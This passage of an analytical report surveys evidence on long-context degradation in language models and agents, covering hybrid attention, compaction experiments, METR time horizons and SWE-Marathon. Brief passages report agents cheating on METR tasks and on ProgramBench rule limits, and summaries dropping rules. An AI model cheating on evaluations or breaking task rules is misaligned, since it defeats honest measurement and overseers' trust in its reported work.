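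The OneRec team's results look more favourable to hybrids. The team's first design, Kwai Summary Attention, inserts a summary token after every eight tokens of text. Three out of four layers attend to recent text in full and to older text only through the summaries, while every fourth layer uses full attention. Version 2 combines the summaries, so that one entry can represent 1,024 tokens, and replaces the remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones. The table shows *RULER* scores for models of two sizes, with retention relative to the score at 4,000 tokens.

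| Model | 4,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | Retention at 64,000 | Retention at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9B, full attention | 76.1 | 65.3 | 48.8 | 86% | 64% |
| 1.9B, linear hybrid | 79.8 | 69.4 | 59.9 | 87% | 75% |
| 1.9B, Kwai version 1 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 65.4 | 87% | 81% |
| 1.9B, Kwai version 2 | 81.5 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 85% | 80% |
| 4B, full attention | 92.9 | 78.2 | 65.9 | 84% | 71% |
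| 4B, linear hybrid | 86.4 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 85% | 79% |
| 4B, Kwai version 1 | 93.0 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 82% | 77% |
| 4B, Kwai version 2 | 93.4 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 86% | 80% |

At 128,000 tokens, every hybrid in the table keeps more of its score than the full-attention model of the same size. This is the best evidence in these experiments that changing the attention mechanism can reduce context rot as well as computation. But at 64,000 tokens all eight models have similar retention, between 82% and 87%. The advantage appears only between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where the smaller full-attention model loses 17 points. That loss may be a general weakness of full attention or a flaw in how these particular models learned to handle the longest inputs. The models are also far smaller than those people use as agents, and Zhipu's full-attention model showed no such weakness compared with its hybrids.

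Retention was similar in versions 1 and 2, so the main benefit of version 2 is efficiency. In the smaller model at 128,000 tokens, version 2 needed 6.3 gibibytes of memory to store the context, compared with 10.6 for version 1 and 24 for full attention. It also processed inputs more than twice as fast as the full-attention model.

*Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* describes another experiment relevant to why performance falls. The team calculated full attention as usual in a 1.9-billion-parameter hybrid model, then kept only the tokens that received the most attention and a stretch of recent text. In a context of 128,000 tokens, the kept tokens made up 4% of the text and had received 83% of the attention. The model scored 66.2 on *RULER* when its full-attention layers used only that 4%, compared with 66.3 when they used the whole text.

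Removing 96% of the text did not change the score. If irrelevant filler had been drawing much attention away from the answer, the score should have risen, so the result suggests that dilution by filler was not the main problem in those layers. The selection kept whatever scored highest, including any close rivals of the right answer, so the result is also compatible with the theory that rivals do more harm than length.

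Sparse selection has a clearer weakness on tasks that depend on the whole text. When the team compared the two versions of the smaller Kwai model at 128,000 tokens, version 2 scored 98.3 at finding a single needle, up from 93.3 for version 1. But on a task that asks for the most frequent words in the text, version 2 scored only 26.7, compared with 45.0 for version 1. A layer that reads only a few thousand selected tokens can find one fact with little computation, but it can't directly count words in the text it skips.

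## Experiments that keep an agent's context short

If an agent can work from short summaries and look up details as needed, its context never gets long, so context rot need not limit how long it runs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this argument for coding, where the files preserve much of the agent's progress. The support is weaker for searches and for tasks where nearly every detail matters. On day-long tasks, a recent Claude model did somewhat better with a million-token window than with a smaller one.

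### One bug fix in a short context

The two main methods are compaction and selective reading. Take the agent that has to stop an online shop from applying a discount code twice. With its full history, it reached 55,500 tokens after eight actions. Suppose the harness instead triggers compaction at 36,000 tokens. The agent crosses that line when it opens the fourth file, before it has run any tests, and the harness tells it to stop and write a handoff note. Belcak and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, used a prompt that asks for six things, which the agent might supply like this:

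- **Objective:** a discount code must reduce the price only once.
- **Established facts:** the cart code reduces the price. The checkout code may reduce it again (not yet verified).
- **Changes made:** none.
- **Checks run:** none.
- **Dead ends:** the email templates mention discounts but do not calculate prices.
- **Remaining plan:** run the tests, remove the second reduction and test again.

The harness then starts a new conversation containing the original instructions, the bug report and the note. If the note is 1,000 tokens long, the context shrinks from 36,500 tokens to 11,500. From then on, the harness compacts once every four or five actions. As long as the notes stay that short, the context never exceeds 40,000 tokens, however many rounds the repair takes.

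Selective reading keeps material from entering the context. The agent searches four files for "discount" and reads about 500 tokens around the best match in each, instead of opening the whole files. It also saves the test output to disk and prints only the 300 tokens about the failing test. The same eight actions now leave 18,100 tokens in the context, and the agent does not need compaction yet.

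Each method can miss information the agent needs. A note may omit a fact that later matters, and a search finds only what the agent thinks to look for. If a function called "apply_promo" makes the second reduction, a search for "discount" may miss it, while an agent that opened the whole file might notice it.

### Long tasks with frequent compaction

Belcak and colleagues compared keeping an agent's full history with compacting it on six benchmarks of long tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer GPT 5.6 Sol. The table shows scores on four of the benchmarks under the loosest and tightest limits on context size, for which the harness triggered compaction at 36,000 and 12,000 tokens respectively. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, and FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

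| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, 48,000 limit | Opus 4.5, 16,000 limit | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, 48,000 limit | GPT 5.6 Sol, 16,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 |
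| FRAMES | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 87.1 |

Across all six benchmarks and every limit, compaction changed Opus 4.5's score by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4.

Compaction clearly did little harm, but most of these tasks were too short to be much evidence about very long runs. With full histories, the median task on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench peaked at between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model, so under the 48,000-token limit it never triggered compaction. GPT 5.6 Sol solved 22 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems under that limit than with full histories. But the harness compacted only 0.4 times per problem on average, so more than half of the problems can't have involved any compaction, and some of the gain is probably chance.

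The 16,000-token limit is a better test because the median task in the table involved at least one compaction at that limit. Scores fell in six of the eight comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. On FRAMES, both models lost points at every limit.

Smaller open models did less well. Under the tightest limit, all five tested lost points on SWE-bench Verified. The losses ranged from 3.6 points for Qwen 3.6 27B to 49.4 for Qwen 3 Coder Next, with Step 3.7 Flash losing 13.4. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved only 3.6% of the problems, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

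In the most extreme version, the harness cleared the conversation after every action and kept only a running description of the state of the task. Compared with keeping the full history, Opus 4.5 scored 0.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, while GPT 5.6 Sol scored 2.0 and 3.3 points lower. The 3.3-point drop is three tasks out of 89. The median peak context was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues suggest training models to work this way from the start.

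### Long inputs and overflow

For tasks with long inputs, the team stored the documents as files and had the agent search them. The baseline was supposed to receive the whole input. The selective-reading scores below come from agents with a 16,000-token limit, except on the needle test, where the limit was 48,000 tokens.

| Test | Input length (tokens unless stated) | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, selective reading | GPT 5.6 Sol, full input | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective reading |
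|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 on average | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Counting-Stars (exact answers) | 4,000–128,000 | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| LOONG | about 170,000 on average | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| *LongBench v2* | 8,000 to 2 million words | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Needle test | 16,000–500,000 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| *RULER* | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
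| BABILong | 64,000–1,000,000 | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The changes for Opus 4.5 range from −0.4 to +40 points, but the largest gains are poor evidence of context rot. Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, so all of the *RULER* inputs and many of those in the needle test and BABILong were too long for it. Belcak and colleagues do not state how they scored those inputs. The needle scores of exactly 60% and 80% are what one would expect if each model answered perfectly at some lengths and failed completely at others.

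The token counts support the same conclusion. If each of BABILong's five input lengths were double the previous one and had the same number of questions, the average input would be about 390,000 tokens. The baselines processed only about 130,000 tokens per question, even with GPT 5.6 Sol, whose context window is more than a million tokens. Either the harness cut many inputs short or many requests failed.

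*LongBench v2* has a different problem, which is that Opus 4.5's baseline read only about 35,000 new tokens per question and GPT 5.6 Sol's about 18,000, far too few to cover documents of up to two million words. Both methods seem to have read selectively, which would explain why their scores are so close.

That leaves AA-LCR and Counting-Stars, whose inputs fit into both models' windows. In Counting-Stars, a model must report all 32 numbers hidden in a text. On AA-LCR, selective reading raised Opus 4.5's score by 19 points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by one. On Counting-Stars, it raised the share of exact answers by 16.1 points for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. Reading these inputs whole evidently lowered Opus 4.5's scores a good deal, and the newer model's much less.

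### What a short context saves

Cost is a separate reason to keep contexts short. Each new token takes longer to generate as the context grows, and long contexts use more of a server's memory, so it can handle fewer requests at once. Belcak and colleagues tested three open models and found that each token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window. The difference was smallest for GLM 5.2 and largest for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The team drew request lengths at random, so these ratios compare window sizes, not tokens at exactly those two depths.

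Users might not see these savings. The team estimates that compaction made the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes that providers would charge about a fifth as much per token for a 16,000-token window. At list prices, the tightest limit cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified with Opus 4.5 from $420 to $313. It raised the cost with GPT 5.6 Sol from $168 to $203, as that model wrote about 70% more output.

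### What summaries lose

Belcak and colleagues give an example in which compaction must eventually fail. An agent uses a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and the agent later has to recall one particular toss. An exact record of $n$ tosses needs at least $n$ bits, so a fixed-size summary will eventually lose some results.

They reply that the harness can save every message and give the agent a tool for searching the record. The agent can then look up the toss it needs, so the task becomes another case of selective reading and doesn't require a long context. This works for the coin tosses because the agent knows which one to look up. It works less well when the agent doesn't know that it has forgotten something.

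Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, generalise the coin-toss argument. They prove that the smallest adequate summary is as long as the shortest message that would let someone who had not seen the history answer the same questions equally well. Real summaries can be much less efficient than this ideal. The researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list. The answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors.

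A harness could write each new summary from the full record. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes. Most harnesses therefore summarise the previous summary plus whatever has happened since, so details left out of one summary are also missing from later ones.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested something close to Belcak's reply. Before each compaction, the harness saved the whole conversation to a file, and the summary told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The experiment covered only three papers, with two runs of each, so even that drop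 is uncertain. The saved record may have helped little because the agents' code was already on disk.

That would also explain why the effect of compaction depends on the kind of task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, started with 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three of its attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models cut the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent then continued from the shortened history. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, wrote the summaries.

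| Point of compaction | Search tasks completed | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so more of them can be lost as the run goes on, but a coding agent's edits stay in the files. When Chen and colleagues gave the coding agent the partly edited files but no summary, it still completed 58% to 72% of the tasks.

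These losses look much worse than Belcak's, but the test was also much harsher. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens when compacted, so the summaries had to fit into a few hundred. The agent could also take no more actions than the original run had left, which gave it no spare actions to look anything up again. An agent with its full history might sometimes exceed that limit too, and without testing one under the same limit, it is unclear how much of the 43-point shortfall is due to compaction.

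Summaries can also drop the rules an agent must follow, a more worrying loss that benchmark scores can miss. In the ProgramBench tasks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt had asked for constraints to be kept. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

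A harness can protect the original instructions by repeating them word for word after every compaction, as Belcak's does. It would also have to preserve instructions that a user adds during the run. (Salle and colleagues did not find that forgetting the rules led agents to start breaking them, since the cheating they saw began before the first compaction.)

### A larger window on day-long tasks

The best way to test whether a long context still helps is with an agent that can also fall back on files and notes. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the ByteDance Seed team, contains 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, including scientific analysis, software engineering and formal mathematics. On 42 of them, the team ran Claude Opus 4.8 with both a 200,000-token and a million-token context window. In both setups, the agent could compact its history and had the same kind of workspace.

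The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12, and it led at every checkpoint in between, so the extra history helped the agent more than context rot hurt it. Opus 4.8 did still have some rot, since it lost about a fifth of its GraphWalks search score between 256,000 and a million tokens.

The result contradicts the claim that long contexts are unnecessary, at least if a few points matter. But it supports the more modest claim that an agent can still make progress with a short context. More frequent compaction left the version with the smaller window a few points behind, but that version improved by 1.4 points more than the other between the second hour and the twelfth.

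Restarting from nothing lowered scores more. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts scored 36.1. The restarts deleted the files as well as the conversation, so the difference shows the value of accumulated work in general, not of a long context.

Salle and colleagues found no measurable difference for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 when they moved the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. With so few tasks, they would probably have missed a difference as small as the one in *EdgeBench*.

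### Agents that choose when to compact

Most harnesses compact the context when it reaches a fixed length, which can interrupt an agent halfway through a line of reasoning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model choose when to compact. At regular intervals, the harness gives the model a short checklist for deciding whether to compact or continue. The checklist favours compacting when the agent has just settled part of the task, and continuing when it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. The model must quote its own history to support its answer.

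The table gives average accuracy on three search benchmarks, with 150 questions from each.

| Model | No compaction | Compaction at a fixed length | Model chooses, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Choosing when to compact added about as much accuracy as compaction itself, and the runs cost roughly half as much as those without compaction. The checklist was essential, because when GLM-4.7-Flash chose when to compact without it, accuracy was 41.0%, no better than when compacting at a fixed length. The gain over no compaction does not come only from reduced rot, because agents without compaction had to stop when their context windows were full.

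A second experiment, on competition mathematics, shows how much the timing of compaction can matter. When its context was compacted at fixed intervals, a small Qwen model changed 1,486 wrong answers to right ones after a summary, but also 1,009 right answers to wrong ones. Skipping compaction whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4% to 52.9%. No agent could follow that rule perfectly, since it would have to know which answers were right.

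All of these models have open weights. Li and colleagues note that leading commercial models may be better at recognising when their contexts have become a problem, in which case they would gain less from a checklist.

### Recursive language models

Selective reading and summaries work best when most of the text is irrelevant, so they are poorly suited to counting and comparing items across a whole document. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses this by storing the input as a variable in a programming session. The main model at first sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short opening passage. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece and combines the answers.

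For example, to count complaints in 5,000 customer messages, the program could use a separate model call to classify each message and then add up the results itself. The calls together cover the whole input, but no single call has a long context.

The OOLONG comparison, which tests totals across many small pieces of text, used 50 questions with inputs of about 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 44% when it read the input directly, 46% with compaction and 56% as a recursive model. On a harder version that asks about pairs of items, with 20 questions and inputs of only 32,000 tokens, it scored 0.1 both directly and with compaction, and 58.0 as a recursive model. Compaction can't help much when the answer depends on nearly every line, because any summary must leave something out. However, the compaction agent was at a disadvantage because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote its summaries. The recursive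 model also cost about three times as much as a direct call on OOLONG ($0.43 per question compared with $0.14).

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two open models and 20 questions per test. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% on OOLONG when it read the input directly and 60.0% as a recursive model. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to improve from 0% to 42.1%, but Wang found that in the direct runs it had often reached the right answer and failed only to give it in the required format. On a simple needle test, both models scored 100% directly and did worse with recursion, which mostly adds chances for error when a model can already handle the input. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3.

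### Whether compaction helps newer models less

If context rot is temporary, the benefit of a shorter context should shrink from one model generation to the next. Belcak's results fit this prediction. GPT 5.6 Sol gained much less from selective reading than Opus 4.5, which is about eight months older, on the two tests whose inputs fit in both models' context windows. With selective reading, the two models scored within a point of each other on AA-LCR, as if it had removed a handicap that only the older model had. But the models come from different companies, so the difference may not be due to age. For search agents, Xia and colleagues found no clear decline in the benefit from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.0.

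*EdgeBench* is also consistent with newer models having less context rot, since a recent model did better with more context. But it doesn't establish a trend, because it doesn't include the same comparison for an older model.

The reset check has a further difficulty. The net effect of compaction is the harm from rot that it removes, minus the harm from the information that it loses:

$$\text{net effect} = \text{rot removed} - \text{information lost}$$

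Newer models may reduce both the harm from context rot and the harm from information lost in summaries. When Salle and colleagues lowered the compaction threshold from 260,000 tokens to 160,000, GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. In *CompAct-Bench*, where the same agent continued from every summary, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote better summaries than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 65.5% to its 51.5%. The newer GLM and Qwen models also beat their predecessors, by 5 and 6 points. Compaction could therefore remain worthwhile even as rot declines, because summaries lose less. A net effect near zero, like most of Belcak's results on long tasks, could mean that both harms are small or that two larger ones cancel out. Shortened histories did harm on Mittal's short tasks, perhaps because there was almost no rot to remove.

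Training also affects how much a model gains from resets, as with the model Tongyi Lab trained to work from notes. *CompactionRL* reports that reinforcement learning without compaction can make a model worse at working with it. On a 200-problem sample from SWE-bench Verified, one model's score with compaction fell from 50.5% to 48.2% after this training, although it scored 52.5% without compaction. Another model's score with compaction rose from 59.8% to 62.5% after the same kind of training. A model trained mainly on long, uninterrupted histories may therefore gain little from resets even if it has as much context rot as other models.

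## Observation of long autonomous runs and everyday use

AI agents now complete tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week, and teams of agents have spent weeks on single projects. Context rot has evidently not confined agents to short jobs. But longer runs don't prove that context rot has shrunk, because they could also result from harnesses that avoid long contexts or models that make fewer mistakes at each step. People who use long contexts every day disagree about the length at which problems start, and they often can't tell whether the model or the software around it is the cause.

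### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known record comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

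$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ were 1 (an invented value), a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a week-long horizon has not necessarily worked for a week or filled a week's worth of context. METR also doesn't count work as long if it splits easily into short pieces, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems or a search for needles in ten million words. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who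 remembers the earlier attempts, so the agent has to use its history well.

### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives later figures of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

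The year ended near the top of that range. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was a little over six months. At the newer rate, the three doublings from 5 hours to 40 would take about 11 months, which is roughly the time between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

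The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks, few of them long. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the larger suite was soon too easy as well. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or longer. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

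Cheating caused a worse problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, so a reported 40-hour horizon might be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

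The new suite also shows how much the trend depends on tasks that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task obviously needs a long context, so these results probably reflect poor judgment more than context rot.

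A detail in METR's account suggests that length is not the main reason agents fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If random slips caused most failures, and every task had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's success depended largely on the task. Context rot could still contribute, since some tasks reliably produce more clutter than others, but the model probably failed many tasks because it could not do something they required.

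### SWE-Marathon

METR's horizons give little information about what happens during a run. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,300 long runs in detail. Its benchmark has 20 software projects, such as building a C compiler, moving the server-management system Kubernetes to another programming language, and cloning the chat application Slack. The researchers estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each. They gave agents between 2 and 10 hours and tested 13 combinations of model and harness.

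Every combination solved less than 30% of the tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, a later talk on the benchmark, Desai (2026) put the best score up to then at 26%, and the leaderboard has changed since. METR's curve would predict a low score for models of that period even without a sudden collapse on long projects. With the same invented slope as before, a model with a 12-hour horizon would solve 23% of 40-hour tasks and 3% of 400-hour ones.

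The average run used 27.2 million tokens and the longest 877 million, but these totals count the same text many times because the harness resends the whole context to the model at every step. In the discount-code example, the context reached 55,500 tokens after eight actions, but the model processed about 225,000 input tokens in total to choose those actions. Across SWE-Marathon, the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, or roughly 150,000 per run. An agent can therefore process hundreds of millions of tokens without its context ever exceeding an ordinary window.

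Desai and colleagues argue that behaviour degrades inside a long context. Their best evidence is that agents sometimes made the same tool call many times in a row, in one case 877 times, and that runs with longer streaks succeeded less often. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the success rate was 41.9% for runs with the shortest streaks and 3.2% for those with the longest. Success also fell with longer streaks in Google's and Moonshot's tools, but not in all five of the main harnesses.

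Repetition could be a symptom of context rot, but an agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem will also repeat itself and fail, even with a short context. Total length had a weaker relationship with success than repetition did. Within each task, the 20% of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the 20% that used the most passed 8.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

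In the same data, one harness, Terminus 2, compacted the history into a summary in 71 scored runs. None of those runs passed, compared with 8.9% of its other runs, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 750 times. But the harness summarises only when a run has become long, which happens more often when the agent is struggling, and some of the weaker models had context windows a fifth as large as the others'. The controlled experiments, in which compaction did little harm to coding agents with strong models, are therefore a better guide to its effect.

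The coding agents failed for different reasons than the search agents that Xia and colleagues studied, most of which stopped early. Among 526 failures that Desai and colleagues could attribute to the agent, 41.6% were programs that did not work and 31.4% were timeouts. Only 7.6% were premature stops, although that share was 15% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Unfinished work is apparently easier for coding agents to detect. The classification has no category for losing track of the context, so context rot could have caused some of the broken programs and timeouts.

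The harness also greatly affected how much a model had to read. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Some repeats would be sensible, such as rerunning tests after an edit. Even so, differences between two models tested in different harnesses may be due as much to the harnesses as to the models.

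Other benchmarks allow still longer runs. The research group Epoch AI runs MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs in a different language. Each attempt has a budget of seven days and ten billion tokens. Agents had not fully solved it by August 2026. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives an agent a series of large requests, each with a budget of several hours. Every request builds on the code the agent wrote for the previous ones.

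### Projects that lasted weeks

The longest successful projects of 2026 used many agents. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days.

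The second project was too large for a single context, so the work had to be spread over many. Willison equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the human proof alone would fill six context windows of a million tokens each.

Formal mathematics suits this division unusually well. Once the proof checker accepts a lemma, another agent can use it after reading only its statement, which may be one line long even when the proof runs to hundreds. An ordinary software module also has an interface that describes how to use it, but that description can be wrong or incomplete, and the instructions and design decisions behind the module may exist only in an old conversation. These projects show that agents can do weeks of connected work without a long context when a machine can check each piece. They are much weaker evidence about work without such a checker.

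### What longer horizons can mean

The largest common context window has stayed at about a million tokens since 2024, while the horizon grew about seventeenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so larger windows can't explain most of the growth. The remaining possible explanations are that models use long contexts better, that harnesses keep contexts short, and that each step has become more reliable.

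More reliable steps could account for all of the increase in run length. Because errors compound across steps, an agent that makes an eighth as many errors per step can run about eight times as long, even if its context rot stays the same. Better harnesses could also account for much of the increase. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model, sometimes a commercial one such as Claude Code or Codex, so its horizons measure the model and harness together. The MRCR and GraphWalks scores are also good evidence that the models got better at using long inputs over the same period.

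A record of longer and longer tasks doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed. Measuring that takes an experiment like *EdgeBench*'s, which ran one model with two window sizes and found a difference of 4.4 points after 12 hours. If that result is typical, using a very long context well helps, but most of what an agent achieves in a day doesn't depend on it.

### What products do by default

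In March 2026 Anthropic began offering the full million-token window of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at its standard price. Seven months earlier, it had charged twice the standard input price for Sonnet 4 on prompts above 200,000 tokens. Willison noted that Google and OpenAI still charged extra at the time, above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 272,000 for GPT-5.4. The lower price shows that long contexts have become cheaper to serve or that Anthropic wants people to use them, but it doesn't show how well the models handle them.

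Coding tools are more cautious about long contexts than the models' advertised windows suggest. Claude Code compacts long sessions automatically. In SWE-Marathon's runs, Codex gave GPT-5.5 a 400,000-token window, although OpenAI offered developers the same model with a million-token window. Cost could explain both choices just as well as context rot. A newer Claude Code feature, released with Opus 4.8, lets the main conversation only direct the work while other agents carry it out in their own contexts.

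The companies also give different advice. Google Cloud tells developers to start by putting everything into the window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) treats choosing tokens as an engineering problem of getting the most out of them despite "the inherent constraints of LLMs". Anthropic's older tips on long documents, which Willison summarised in 2024, recommend placing the documents first and the question last, and asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it answers. Du and colleagues later found that a very similar technique, having the model recite the evidence, recovered part of the accuracy that weaker models lost to padding.

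Software makers outside the laboratories seem to have settled on a common design. Chase (2026), in *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, describes it as a model that runs in a loop and calls tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. (Chase heads LangChain, which sells agent software.) The agent can save its work in the sandbox's files, so it can lose parts of its conversation without losing that work.

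### Where users say trouble starts

In *Don't trust large context windows*, the developer Garrit (May 2026) adopted a video's division of the context window into a "smart zone" and a "dumb zone", with the border at about 100,000 tokens regardless of the advertised size. Garrit objects to automatic compaction because it starts only after the agent has worked in the dumb zone, and because the degraded model then writes the summary. Garrit's remedy is to open a new session with a handwritten specification.

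Programmers disagreed about almost every part of the article when computersuck (2026) posted it on the forum Hacker News in June.

| User | Model | Where trouble starts (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bolwin | Claude Opus | about 60,000 |
| csomar | GLM | about 120,000 |
| embedding-shape | Models in Codex | about 150,000 |
| csomar | Claude Opus | 200,000–300,000 |
| arcanemachiner | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 200,000 |
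| arcanemachiner | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 350,000 |
| arcanemachiner | Claude Fable | still good beyond 400,000 |
| danielbln | Not stated | 600,000–700,000 |
| kelnos | Claude Opus | about 900,000 |

The most useful reports come from people who compare several models while working in the same way. arcanemachiner saw steady improvement over three models, though in what the commenter called limited testing. csomar gave an unusually concrete example, a project that needs a special build command. After a certain context length, the models stop using that command and run the standard one. This is an accidental needle test, in which the distractor is the standard command the models learned in training.

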